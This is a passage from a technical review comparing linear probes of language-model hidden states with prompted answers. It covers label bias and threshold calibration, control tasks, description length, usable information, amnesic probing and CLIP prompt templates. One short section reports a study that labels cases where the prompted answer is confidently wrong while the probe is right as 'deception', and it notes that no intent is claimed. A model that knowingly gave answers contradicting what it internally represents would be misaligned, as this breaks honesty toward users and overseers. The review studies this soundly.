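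For the 8B model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's, but its free-text answers were less accurate than the 4B model's. This was because the 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies, not because of the threshold. Forcing it to choose between the two avoided the problem without any fitting.

Before instruction tuning, the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES to nearly everything, so the offset doesn't come from training models to please people.

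The offset varies with the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a forced choice depends only on the margins and the threshold. More informatively, the margin's AUC varied between prompts two to eight times less than accuracy did. Arbitrary answer labels caused a different failure. When the prompt asked for "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" otherwise, the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of options. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because the model ranked nearly every pair backwards.

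### Worked examples and label bias

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as fitting a threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples did little to help the model tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. They did change how some items ranked, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than a better threshold could achieve.

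Earlier research also suggests that examples do more than teach the task. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) describes a study by Min and colleagues in which random labels on the worked examples barely reduced accuracy in several classification tasks. A model can't learn from such examples which label belongs with which input, but it can learn the format and the possible answers. Examples can also bias a model toward wrong answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave all the examples the same label, and accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models.

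Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had already traced much of the instability of GPT-3's answers to label bias, a preference for some answers whatever the input. In a test on film reviews, changing only the order of four worked examples moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They identified three sources of bias:

- GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples.
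- It favoured labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative.
- It favoured words that are common in its training data. In a test with equally many items per topic, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Usually, the probabilities simply shifted. For one prompt, raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy.

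To correct the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a text that has no content, such as "N/A", and measured the probability $p_c^{\text{N/A}}$ of each label $c$. They then chose the label with the highest corrected score:

$$\frac{p_c}{p_c^{\text{N/A}}}$$

For one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. The correction divides a review's probabilities by these values. A review with a 60% probability of being positive then scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. This moves the cut-off for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. In a test on sorting news by topic without examples, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 43.9% to 73.9%.

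The same correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic items only to 55.9%. The estimated offset changed by two standard deviations depending on which placeholder Villuri and colleagues used. *Batch Calibration* (2023) suggests a reason, which is that a placeholder can carry meaning. On tasks that compare two texts, putting "N/A" in both places can bias the model towards saying that one follows from the other, because the two match.

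Probes can have misplaced thresholds too, as the Volvo example showed. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) applied a probe to new kinds of video to predict whether a model had seen enough to answer a question. Where positive cases were much rarer than in training, the probe labelled almost everything "ready" at its old threshold. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the gap to the best possible threshold. Comparing a probe that has a fitted threshold with a prompt that has a default one therefore favours the probe for a reason mostly unrelated to what the hidden states contain.

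### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe with the margin to find out why.

| Diagnosis | Probe | Logit margin | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | moving the threshold |
| Concealed | ranks well | near chance | using the hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | neither |

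"Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing in the hidden states. The model might still solve the task if it could reason in writing.

They tested the scheme on a maze task. The prompt lists an ant's moves, such as "move 3 units left", and proposes a final position, which the model has to accept or reject. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another maze, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. The last column below gives the AUC of a probe when the prompt contained only the proposed answer.

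| Task | Logit margin | Probe | Probe, proposed answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.817 |
| Mazes with 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 | 0.500 |
| Mazes with 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.500 |

The results on the longer mazes fit the "absent" diagnosis, which shows that the probe doesn't always find an answer when a researcher looks for one. The results on the shorter mazes fit less well with the claim that hidden knowledge is mostly a threshold problem. The margin retains only 43% of the probe's lead over chance on the shorter mazes, compared with 83% on the logic task, so the shorter mazes are closer to "concealed" than to "miscalibrated".

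The last column suggests why the logic task gives a more favourable result. A probe could reach 0.817 without the premises, so much of the signal is how plausible a conclusion sounds. The premises also matter, since for invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid one in different roles, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. But plausibility may be easier for a model to convert into a YES than a position it has computed, and the mazes are the only task here that fully removes plausibility.

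### What the visible answer gives away

The logic and maze tasks fix the form of the answer. When a model writes its own answer instead, a probe may pick up visible features of the text. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten of these visible features, including length, format and completeness.

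When answers were marked by keyword matching, the visible features and the probe did about equally well on new problems, with AUCs of 0.870 and 0.856. Keyword matching also accepted too many answers, 15.7% compared with 5.5% for two stronger language models acting as judges. With the judges' labels, the visible features clearly beat the probe in the 4B model, with AUCs of 0.947 and 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so their wrong answers tended to be recognizable from the text.

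*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often matches or beats more elaborate methods of detecting false answers. False answers in the paper tended to be longer than true ones. A probe that learned such a cue on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

These results show that a probe's success on freely written answers is weak evidence of hidden knowledge until the probe beats a classifier that sees only the text. The hidden states could still contain more than the text.

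### Confident answers and uncertain probes

Calibration can also refer to confidence rather than the position of a threshold. In this sense, a method is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes were better calibrated than prompted answers, and they attribute much of the probes' advantage to this. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-way questions. The table gives GPT-J's accuracies.

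| Method | General yes-or-no questions | Science questions | True or false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

In many of the disagreements, the prompted model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. Some researchers had compared such disagreements to lying, but the pattern that would best fit that description, a confidently right probe and a confidently wrong answer, was common only for the true or false claims. Liu and colleagues label this pattern "deception" but don't claim that the models intend anything.

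Better calibration raises accuracy on two-way questions only if it moves some probabilities across the 50% line, because an answer with a probability of 51% counts the same as one with 99%. On the true or false claims, the prompt scored 50.4%, about the same as Qwen3-0.6B scored by always answering YES. A misplaced threshold might explain a large part of the 21-point gap there. Accuracies alone can't confirm this, but an AUC for the prompted probabilities would.

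Averaging the probe's and the prompt's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The prompted answers therefore contained some information that the probe missed. This doesn't contradict the argument about stages, because the probe used the hidden state after the proposed answer, while the prompted probabilities came from hidden states before it. A linear probe also doesn't make the best possible use of a hidden state.

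### Asking a model about language

Information can also be lost when researchers ask a model for a judgment instead of measuring the probabilities it assigns. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on grammar. They measured whether a model gives a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". They also asked the model which sentence is better English, or whether one of them is a good sentence. Across six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, measuring the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking.

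Here the information is lost outside the four stages. A question about a sentence is a different input from the sentence itself, so it produces different hidden states. The model has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned about grammar to the quoted sentence and express the result as "Yes" or "1". It may fail at any of these steps even if it assigns the grammatical sentence a much higher probability when continuing a text.

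Developmental psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands. They are features of a test that make it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, as when a child fails because the instructions are confusing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these demands weigh more on weaker models. They used 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared asking about language with reading probabilities. They also compared writing the answer to a reasoning problem with choosing it from a list. For the tests scored by accuracy, they measured the gap between methods in log odds,

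$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is accuracy, so that a point near 100% counts for more than a point near 50%.

For word prediction, grammar and number puzzles, the gap shrank as model size increased. It also shrank during the training of one model, OLMo 7B. For trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the effect of size was not statistically significant, and the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family. Still, a poor prompted score from a small model is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than the same score from a large one.

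In newer models, prompting sometimes works better than comparing the probabilities of sentences. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. For example, the right answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Probabilities gave better results than prompts in the smaller models, but Gemma 4 31B chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time when the prompt showed it both, well above its score from probabilities. Pasternak suggests that models rarely write emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities of both sentences less reliable. Consistent with this, replacing capitals and italics with random symbols generally lowered accuracy more for the probability method than for the choice between two sentences.

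Pasternak's results also show that task demands involve more than a misplaced threshold. When the models judged one sentence at a time, they scored a point if

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{No}\mid\text{good})} > \log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{No}\mid\text{bad})}$$

Comparing the logit margins of the good and the bad sentence cancels out a general preference for "Yes", but yes-or-no prompts were still generally the weakest method.

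A model's prompted answers may not reflect its own probabilities, even when they are accurate. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models and found high accuracy both with prompting and with direct measurement of probabilities. But they found no evidence that a model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities any better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model.

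### How much hidden knowledge is left?

A misplaced threshold explains why a model with good internal information can answer at chance, but it can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions. They compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. The other finding by Villuri and colleagues, that the margin ranks items nearly as well as the probe, could challenge Gekhman and colleagues' claim.

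The two studies differ on that point, even though their larger models are of similar size. One likely reason is that a logic problem contains everything the model needs, while a factual question requires it to retrieve something from its parameters. Villuri and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters on artificial yes-or-no problems in English, so the advantage of 0.008 may not hold for factual recall.

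How far linear probes outperform a model's own answers varies between multiple-choice tests. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained linear probes to predict the right option and compared them with the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes scored about 20 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but less than one point higher on most tests of school and university knowledge. The gap on TruthfulQA was at least 14 points in each of five models, including Qwen3 14B.

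Park and colleagues trained a second probe to predict which option the model would choose, then edited the hidden states so that this probe's scores matched those of the probe for the right option. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%. The edits mostly changed directions that the output layer doesn't use for the answer symbols, so they did more than shift the final logits. This is evidence of a problem before the threshold. But the study didn't compare the edits with a simple correction for label bias, which might have produced some of the same gains. For example, on a test of social stereotypes, "undetermined" was right about half the time, but Llama chose it for only 13% to 27% of questions.

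Even a small difference in AUC can matter in practice, because AUC averages over every possible cut-off. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. They compared a probe with the model's probability of answering YES, so the position of the threshold didn't affect the comparison. A person who could check only the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores would catch 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors by using the probe, depending on the model and dataset. For Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, the gain was 9.3 points, although the AUCs didn't clearly differ. The probes worked less well on datasets they weren't trained on.

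A probe may also find information that the outputs don't show but that has little to do with the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems. Linear probes detected the planted errors with an AUC above 0.98 in every model, while measures of uncertainty in the output reached at most 0.70. The comparison is uneven, because uncertainty about the next token isn't an answer to the question of whether the earlier text contains a mistake. The same probes were close to chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

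## Does a trained probe read knowledge or learn the task?

A trained probe usually reads some of the model's knowledge and learns some of the task itself, and its score alone doesn't show how much of each. When a probe scores well, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, does the representation encode the property, "or has the probe just learned the task?" If hidden states only identify each word, a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which words are nouns, even if the model treats nouns like any other word. A hand-written zero-shot prompt has no labels to learn from, so a probe can outscore it without finding anything the model learned in training.

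### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the text and the set of labels but gives each word in the vocabulary a label at random. In the part-of-speech version, "dog" might be labelled a preposition and "the" a verb in every sentence. No model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

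They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech and about 40,000 training sentences. The table compares a linear probe with small neural networks that have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

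The three probes are equally accurate on real labels. But the large network learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe is far more selective, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though it still learned 71.2% of the random labels.

Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a score comes from the model. A probe that can memorise may not need to do so to score well, so the linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that ELMo contributed 26 of the probe's 97.2 points.

 

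*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, selectivity conflicted with the paper's other tests. Its probe, a trained prompt, learned 74.5% of random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones, which gave it the lowest selectivity of the probes compared. The likely reason is that a probe can look up a word's random label only if the representation identifies the word. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the model as well as the probe.

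The random labels also have to be as predictable from a suspected shortcut as the real labels are. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, which left position as informative as before. The probes' AUC was still higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, on average by 0.26 for a Qwen model and 0.28 for a Llama model.

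### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Random labels can't show whether the model's training mattered, so researchers probe a network with the same architecture but random parameters. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network, and a linear probe on its output labeled 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first trained layer. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the trained layer led by 9.8 points. An untrained network can score well because random mixing preserves much of the information in its input, and the probe learns from its labels how to use that information.

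Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, use this comparison to distinguish two claims. A property is decodable if a probe can extract it from a frozen model, but it is emergent from pre-training only if trained weights do better than random ones. They trained four small language models on Wikipedia articles and tested whether probes could pick out the words that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" F1, which here measures overlap with the right answer from 0 to 100, was 36 to 45 for the trained models and 24 to 26 for untrained ones, so pre-training added 12 to 19 points.

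Their models were not entirely frozen, because the word embeddings could adapt to the task. In the smallest model, embeddings make up about 4.0 million of the 4.4 million parameters. The embeddings in the untrained models could adapt too, so the comparison is still reasonable, but the scores of 36 to 45 may be higher than a linear readout would achieve on a fully frozen model.

A raw-input baseline is a classifier trained directly on the input, without the model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a similar baseline when they probed context-free embeddings for spoken emphasis, which cut their probe's lead to 3.8 points. On freely written answers, a classifier that uses only visible features of the text can match a probe of the hidden states. A tie removes the reason for crediting the model with the information, though the hidden states may still contain it.

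### How many labels does the probe need?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of help from labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this help by imagining a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and its predictions shorten the next batch, because a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total is the description length:

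$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in batch } i+1)$$

The first batch has $t_1$ labels, each with $K$ possible values, and is not compressed. $S$ is the number of batches, and $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ batches.

Encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If 100 labels are enough for a probe to give every later correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each and the total is about 237 bits. If a second probe performs at chance until it has been trained on 500 labels, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the first needs far fewer labels.

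Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a larger probe. On the bottom layer, which represents words without their context, the probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. Accuracy would suggest that this layer encodes the random labels better. Description length correctly ranked the real labels first, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while description length put them in the right order every time.

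Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech test, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first trained layer and 95.7% for a random one, while description length was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one. Showing what training contributed still requires a comparison with an untrained network, because a short description length could reflect a pattern that was already easy to learn from the input.

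### Testing on new kinds of example

A probe can memorise a word's label only if that word is in its training set. Holding out whole words, not just whole sentences, therefore reduces a probe's accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's control task to chance. Any accuracy above chance on the real task must then come from something that different words share. Villuri and colleagues apply the same idea by holding out logical structures, and Buckmann and colleagues by holding out states.

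Holding out categories can't remove a cue that all of them share, though. In the logic test, a probe tested on a new structure could still rely on how plausible the conclusion sounds.

CLIP's results show that a probe's gain can depend closely on where its labels came from. Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on ImageNet, which raised the best CLIP model's accuracy there by 9.2 points over zero-shot prompting, to 85.4%. They then tested the probe and zero-shot prompting on seven other datasets of similar objects, including sketches, video frames and photos taken from unusual angles. The probe's average accuracy was slightly lower than that of zero-shot prompting. The probe was clearly better on only one dataset, ImageNetV2, whose creators had closely followed ImageNet's procedure for collecting photos. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the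 probe was 4.7 points less accurate.

Both classifiers used the same image encoder, so the probe's extra 9.2 points came from weights that suited ImageNet. The probe may have learned which backgrounds usually accompany an object, or how ImageNet's labellers chose between overlapping class names. Radford and colleagues didn't establish which cues it used. These cues were decodable from CLIP's features, but most of the gain can't be explained by the prompt failing to bring out general knowledge of the objects. The same effect could contribute to other gaps between CLIP's probe and zero-shot scores. Measuring it would require a second set of test images from a different source for each task.

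### Is a better probe a better measure?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be simple. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that cross-entropy from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the representation. For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits and a probe of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's representation holds at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. A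 better probe can only bring this estimate closer to the true value. On this view, learning the task is the same as finding the information, so there is no reason to penalise a probe for memorising.

The argument is valid, but it implies that the quantity is nearly useless for studying models. If no two sentences have the same representation, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its representation. BERT's representation then holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and so does the representation from any untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, arguing that a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and that research should turn to how easily a probe can extract information.

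Their experiments support this. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same embedding in every context. BERT's representation can't hold less information than the word alone, yet BERT's estimated advantage for parts of speech was slightly negative in six of 11 languages. With limited data, the probes were evidently less able to use BERT's representations than the simpler embeddings.

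Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition of what can be extracted. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it is no help to a reader who can't decrypt it. They therefore fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and define the usable information in $X$ about $Y$ as

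$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average $-\log p$ for the correct answer that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average that any of them can reach with $X$. The difference measures how much $X$ helps predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ predict $Y$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this difference is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, and if it contains only linear classifiers, the difference is the quantity that a linear probe estimates.

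Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is "yes" when they differ. The mutual information between the state and the label is one bit, since the numbers determine the label. The usable information for a linear classifier is zero, because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). If the next layer computes whether the numbers differ, the usable information rises to one bit even though the network has received no new input. The same reasoning explains how probes of ResNet-50 could improve with depth.

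Under usable information, choosing a linear probe is part of defining what is measured rather than an arbitrary handicap. The choice also suits language models, whose output layer is linear. The original objection still applies, though, because the definition assumes the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$, while a real probe has to learn one from a limited number of labels. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that loosens as $\mathcal{V}$ becomes more complex, which is another argument for simple probes.

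The raw input or an untrained network may also contain plenty of usable information, so the relevant quantity is how much a representation adds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional measure for this purpose, which counts only the information usable beyond some other variable. When that variable is the raw input, the measure formalizes the baseline described above.

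### Trained prompts also learn from labels

Prompts face the same objection once researchers use labelled examples to improve them. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) developed OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a template with lists of numbers and adjusts these without changing BERT. For each relation in LAMA, such as a person's place of birth, they trained the prompt on 800 facts that were not in the test. OptiPrompt got 48.6% of the test facts right, 6.4 percentage points more than AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for effective words.

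BERT need not have already held these facts, even though you can't work out where John Donne was born from where Dante was. Zhong and colleagues showed that training data can help predict such facts, using classifiers that had no access to BERT. Always guessing the most common answer for a relation in the training data was right for 17.3% of the facts. A classifier that linked words in the subject's name to answers was right for 24.6% overall and 62.0% for manufacturers, since it could learn that a Chevrolet Impala comes from Chevrolet.

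They also trained OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT with random parameters, which can't hold any facts. It still got 19.9% right on a slightly reduced test set, mostly by producing the most common answer for each relation. AutoPrompt got none right on the random model, but on the real BERT it too produced the most common answers far too often. Even choosing between readable templates can have this effect. One method's chosen template differed from the hand-written one only by the word "a", but it raised BERT's share of "bishop" answers about people's positions from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true share of 27.3%.

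Zhong and colleagues then split the test facts into easy and hard ones. They called a fact easy if the name-based classifier could predict it, or if a BERT with random parameters or random embeddings could predict it after fine-tuning on the training facts.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

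AutoPrompt's 11-point lead over hand-written prompts shrinks to 2.4 points on hard facts. OptiPrompt's lead over AutoPrompt shrinks less, from 7.4 points on easy facts to 6.3 on hard ones. Weighting the two groups by size attributes about a third of the 6.4-point gain to easy facts. This share is only a rough guide to how much the prompt learned, because BERT may also store many of the easy facts, and some hard ones may follow from patterns that the classifiers missed.

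Petroni and colleagues' argument that a prompted score is a lower bound on what a model knows therefore doesn't apply to trained prompts. Training can also make a prompt worse on particular facts. Antarctica was the most common answer for continents in the training data, and both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

### Decodable but unused

A probe may find information that the model learned but doesn't use for the task at hand. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They train a linear probe for a property, delete the directions it relies on from the hidden states, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label. They then pass the altered hidden states through BERT's output layer.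 As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

Linear probes were 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common label. Yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to establish much.

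The input in this test included the word BERT had to predict, which explains the 94%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Deleting random directions had less effect. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries slightly at this stage, and it may have used them more in earlier layers.

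The removal method has a serious weakness. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with more targeted ones. One of these, mean projection, removes a single direction per label, computed from that label's average hidden state. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

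| Property removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For two of the three properties, the original method did less damage than random deletion. For each of them, it deleted more than 760 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states, so little information of any kind could have survived. Mean projection deletes at most 45 directions, and deleting that many at random does almost no harm. The performance drops from mean projection are smaller, but they are much better evidence that BERT uses these properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

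*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) compares probes with prompts directly and also tests whether models use the information that probes find. Eight language models received text descriptions of engineering sketches, which listed the lines, circles and other elements with their coordinates. The task was to identify the relation between two elements from eight options, such as parallel, tangent or unconstrained. A linear probe predicted the relation from the hidden states of the two elements. When prompted, the model completed a line of the form "Constraint(Ei,Ej) =", and the option whose first token scored highest counted as its answer. No sketch appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives F1 averaged over the eight options, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the models. Guessing would give 0.125.

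| Model | Zero-shot prompt | Probe | Probe of an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.028 | 0.714 | 0.546 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.141 | 0.716 | 0.531 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.257 | 0.709 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.344 | 0.725 | 0.521 |

The gap between probe and prompt ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 across the eight models, but not all of it reflects knowledge that the models failed to express. In every case, a probe of an untrained copy scored higher than the trained model's own answers, and pre-training raised the probe's score by only 0.17 to 0.22. (The scores for untrained copies come from a larger set of test pairs.) A nonlinear classifier trained on the raw coordinates reached about 0.70, while a linear one reached 0.37, so pre-training mainly made information from the input easier for a linear probe to use.

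A second task was to classify a whole sketch as having too few, too many or just enough constraints. Probes scored 0.72 to 0.74, and pre-training accounted for at most 0.05 of that.

Label bias explains some of the poor prompted scores. Mistral chose the same option 99.8% of the time. Using a content-free input to correct for the models' preferences for certain options, as Zhao and colleagues did for GPT-3, raised the prompted scores to between 0.14 and 0.38, which left gaps of 0.35 to 0.56.

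Liang and colleagues then tested whether three of the models use the information. They corrupted one element's input with noise and put its clean hidden state back at a later layer. At layer 4, this restored the original prediction in 75% to 84% of the cases that the noise had changed. However, the probe made these predictions, so the result shows that the hidden state matters to the probe, not that the model uses it to answer. In another test, they added the average difference between "unconstrained" and "parallel" pairs to the hidden states and measured the models' own answers. At the highest strength, at most 7% of answers switched to "parallel", no more than when they added random directions. This is fairly weak evidence that the models don't use the information, since they might represent the relation in a way that one fixed direction doesn't capture.

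Finally, fine-tuning the three models on 400 labelled pairs raised their own scores from between 0.09 and 0.14 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Probes trained on the same pairs scored 0.61 to 0.63, and classifiers that saw only the input reached at most 0.48. The probes' lead over those classifiers is good evidence that the hidden states make the relations easier to learn. The models' large deficit relative to the probes disappeared once they had the same labels, but fine-tuning changes a model, so it may have taught them something about the relations as well as how to report them.

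## How much does the wording of the prompt change each result?

Changing only the wording of a prompt can move a zero-shot score by anywhere from a point or two to tens of points, depending in large part on how the researcher scores the answers. Wording can also change the result of a probe on a language model, because the model computes its hidden states from the question and the surrounding wording together. The prompt template has no effect on a probe of CLIP's image features, because the image encoder never receives the prompt.

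### Templates and averages in CLIP

The simplest zero-shot prompt for CLIP is the class name alone, but a bare name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the text "crane" gives both classes the same embedding. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the word could also mean an athlete. Bare names also differ from the texts in CLIP's training data, which were usually whole sentences about the picture.

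Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the label alone. It doesn't resolve ambiguous labels, since the crane in "A photo of a crane." could still be a bird or a machine. More specific templates help with that kind of error. The researchers used "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." for pets and variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}." for satellite images.

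They gained another 3.5 points on ImageNet by averaging over 80 templates. If $t_{c,j}$ is the embedding of template $j$ filled with the name of class $c$, the weights for that class are

$$\bar t_c = \frac{\sum_j t_{c,j}}{\lVert \sum_j t_{c,j} \rVert}$$

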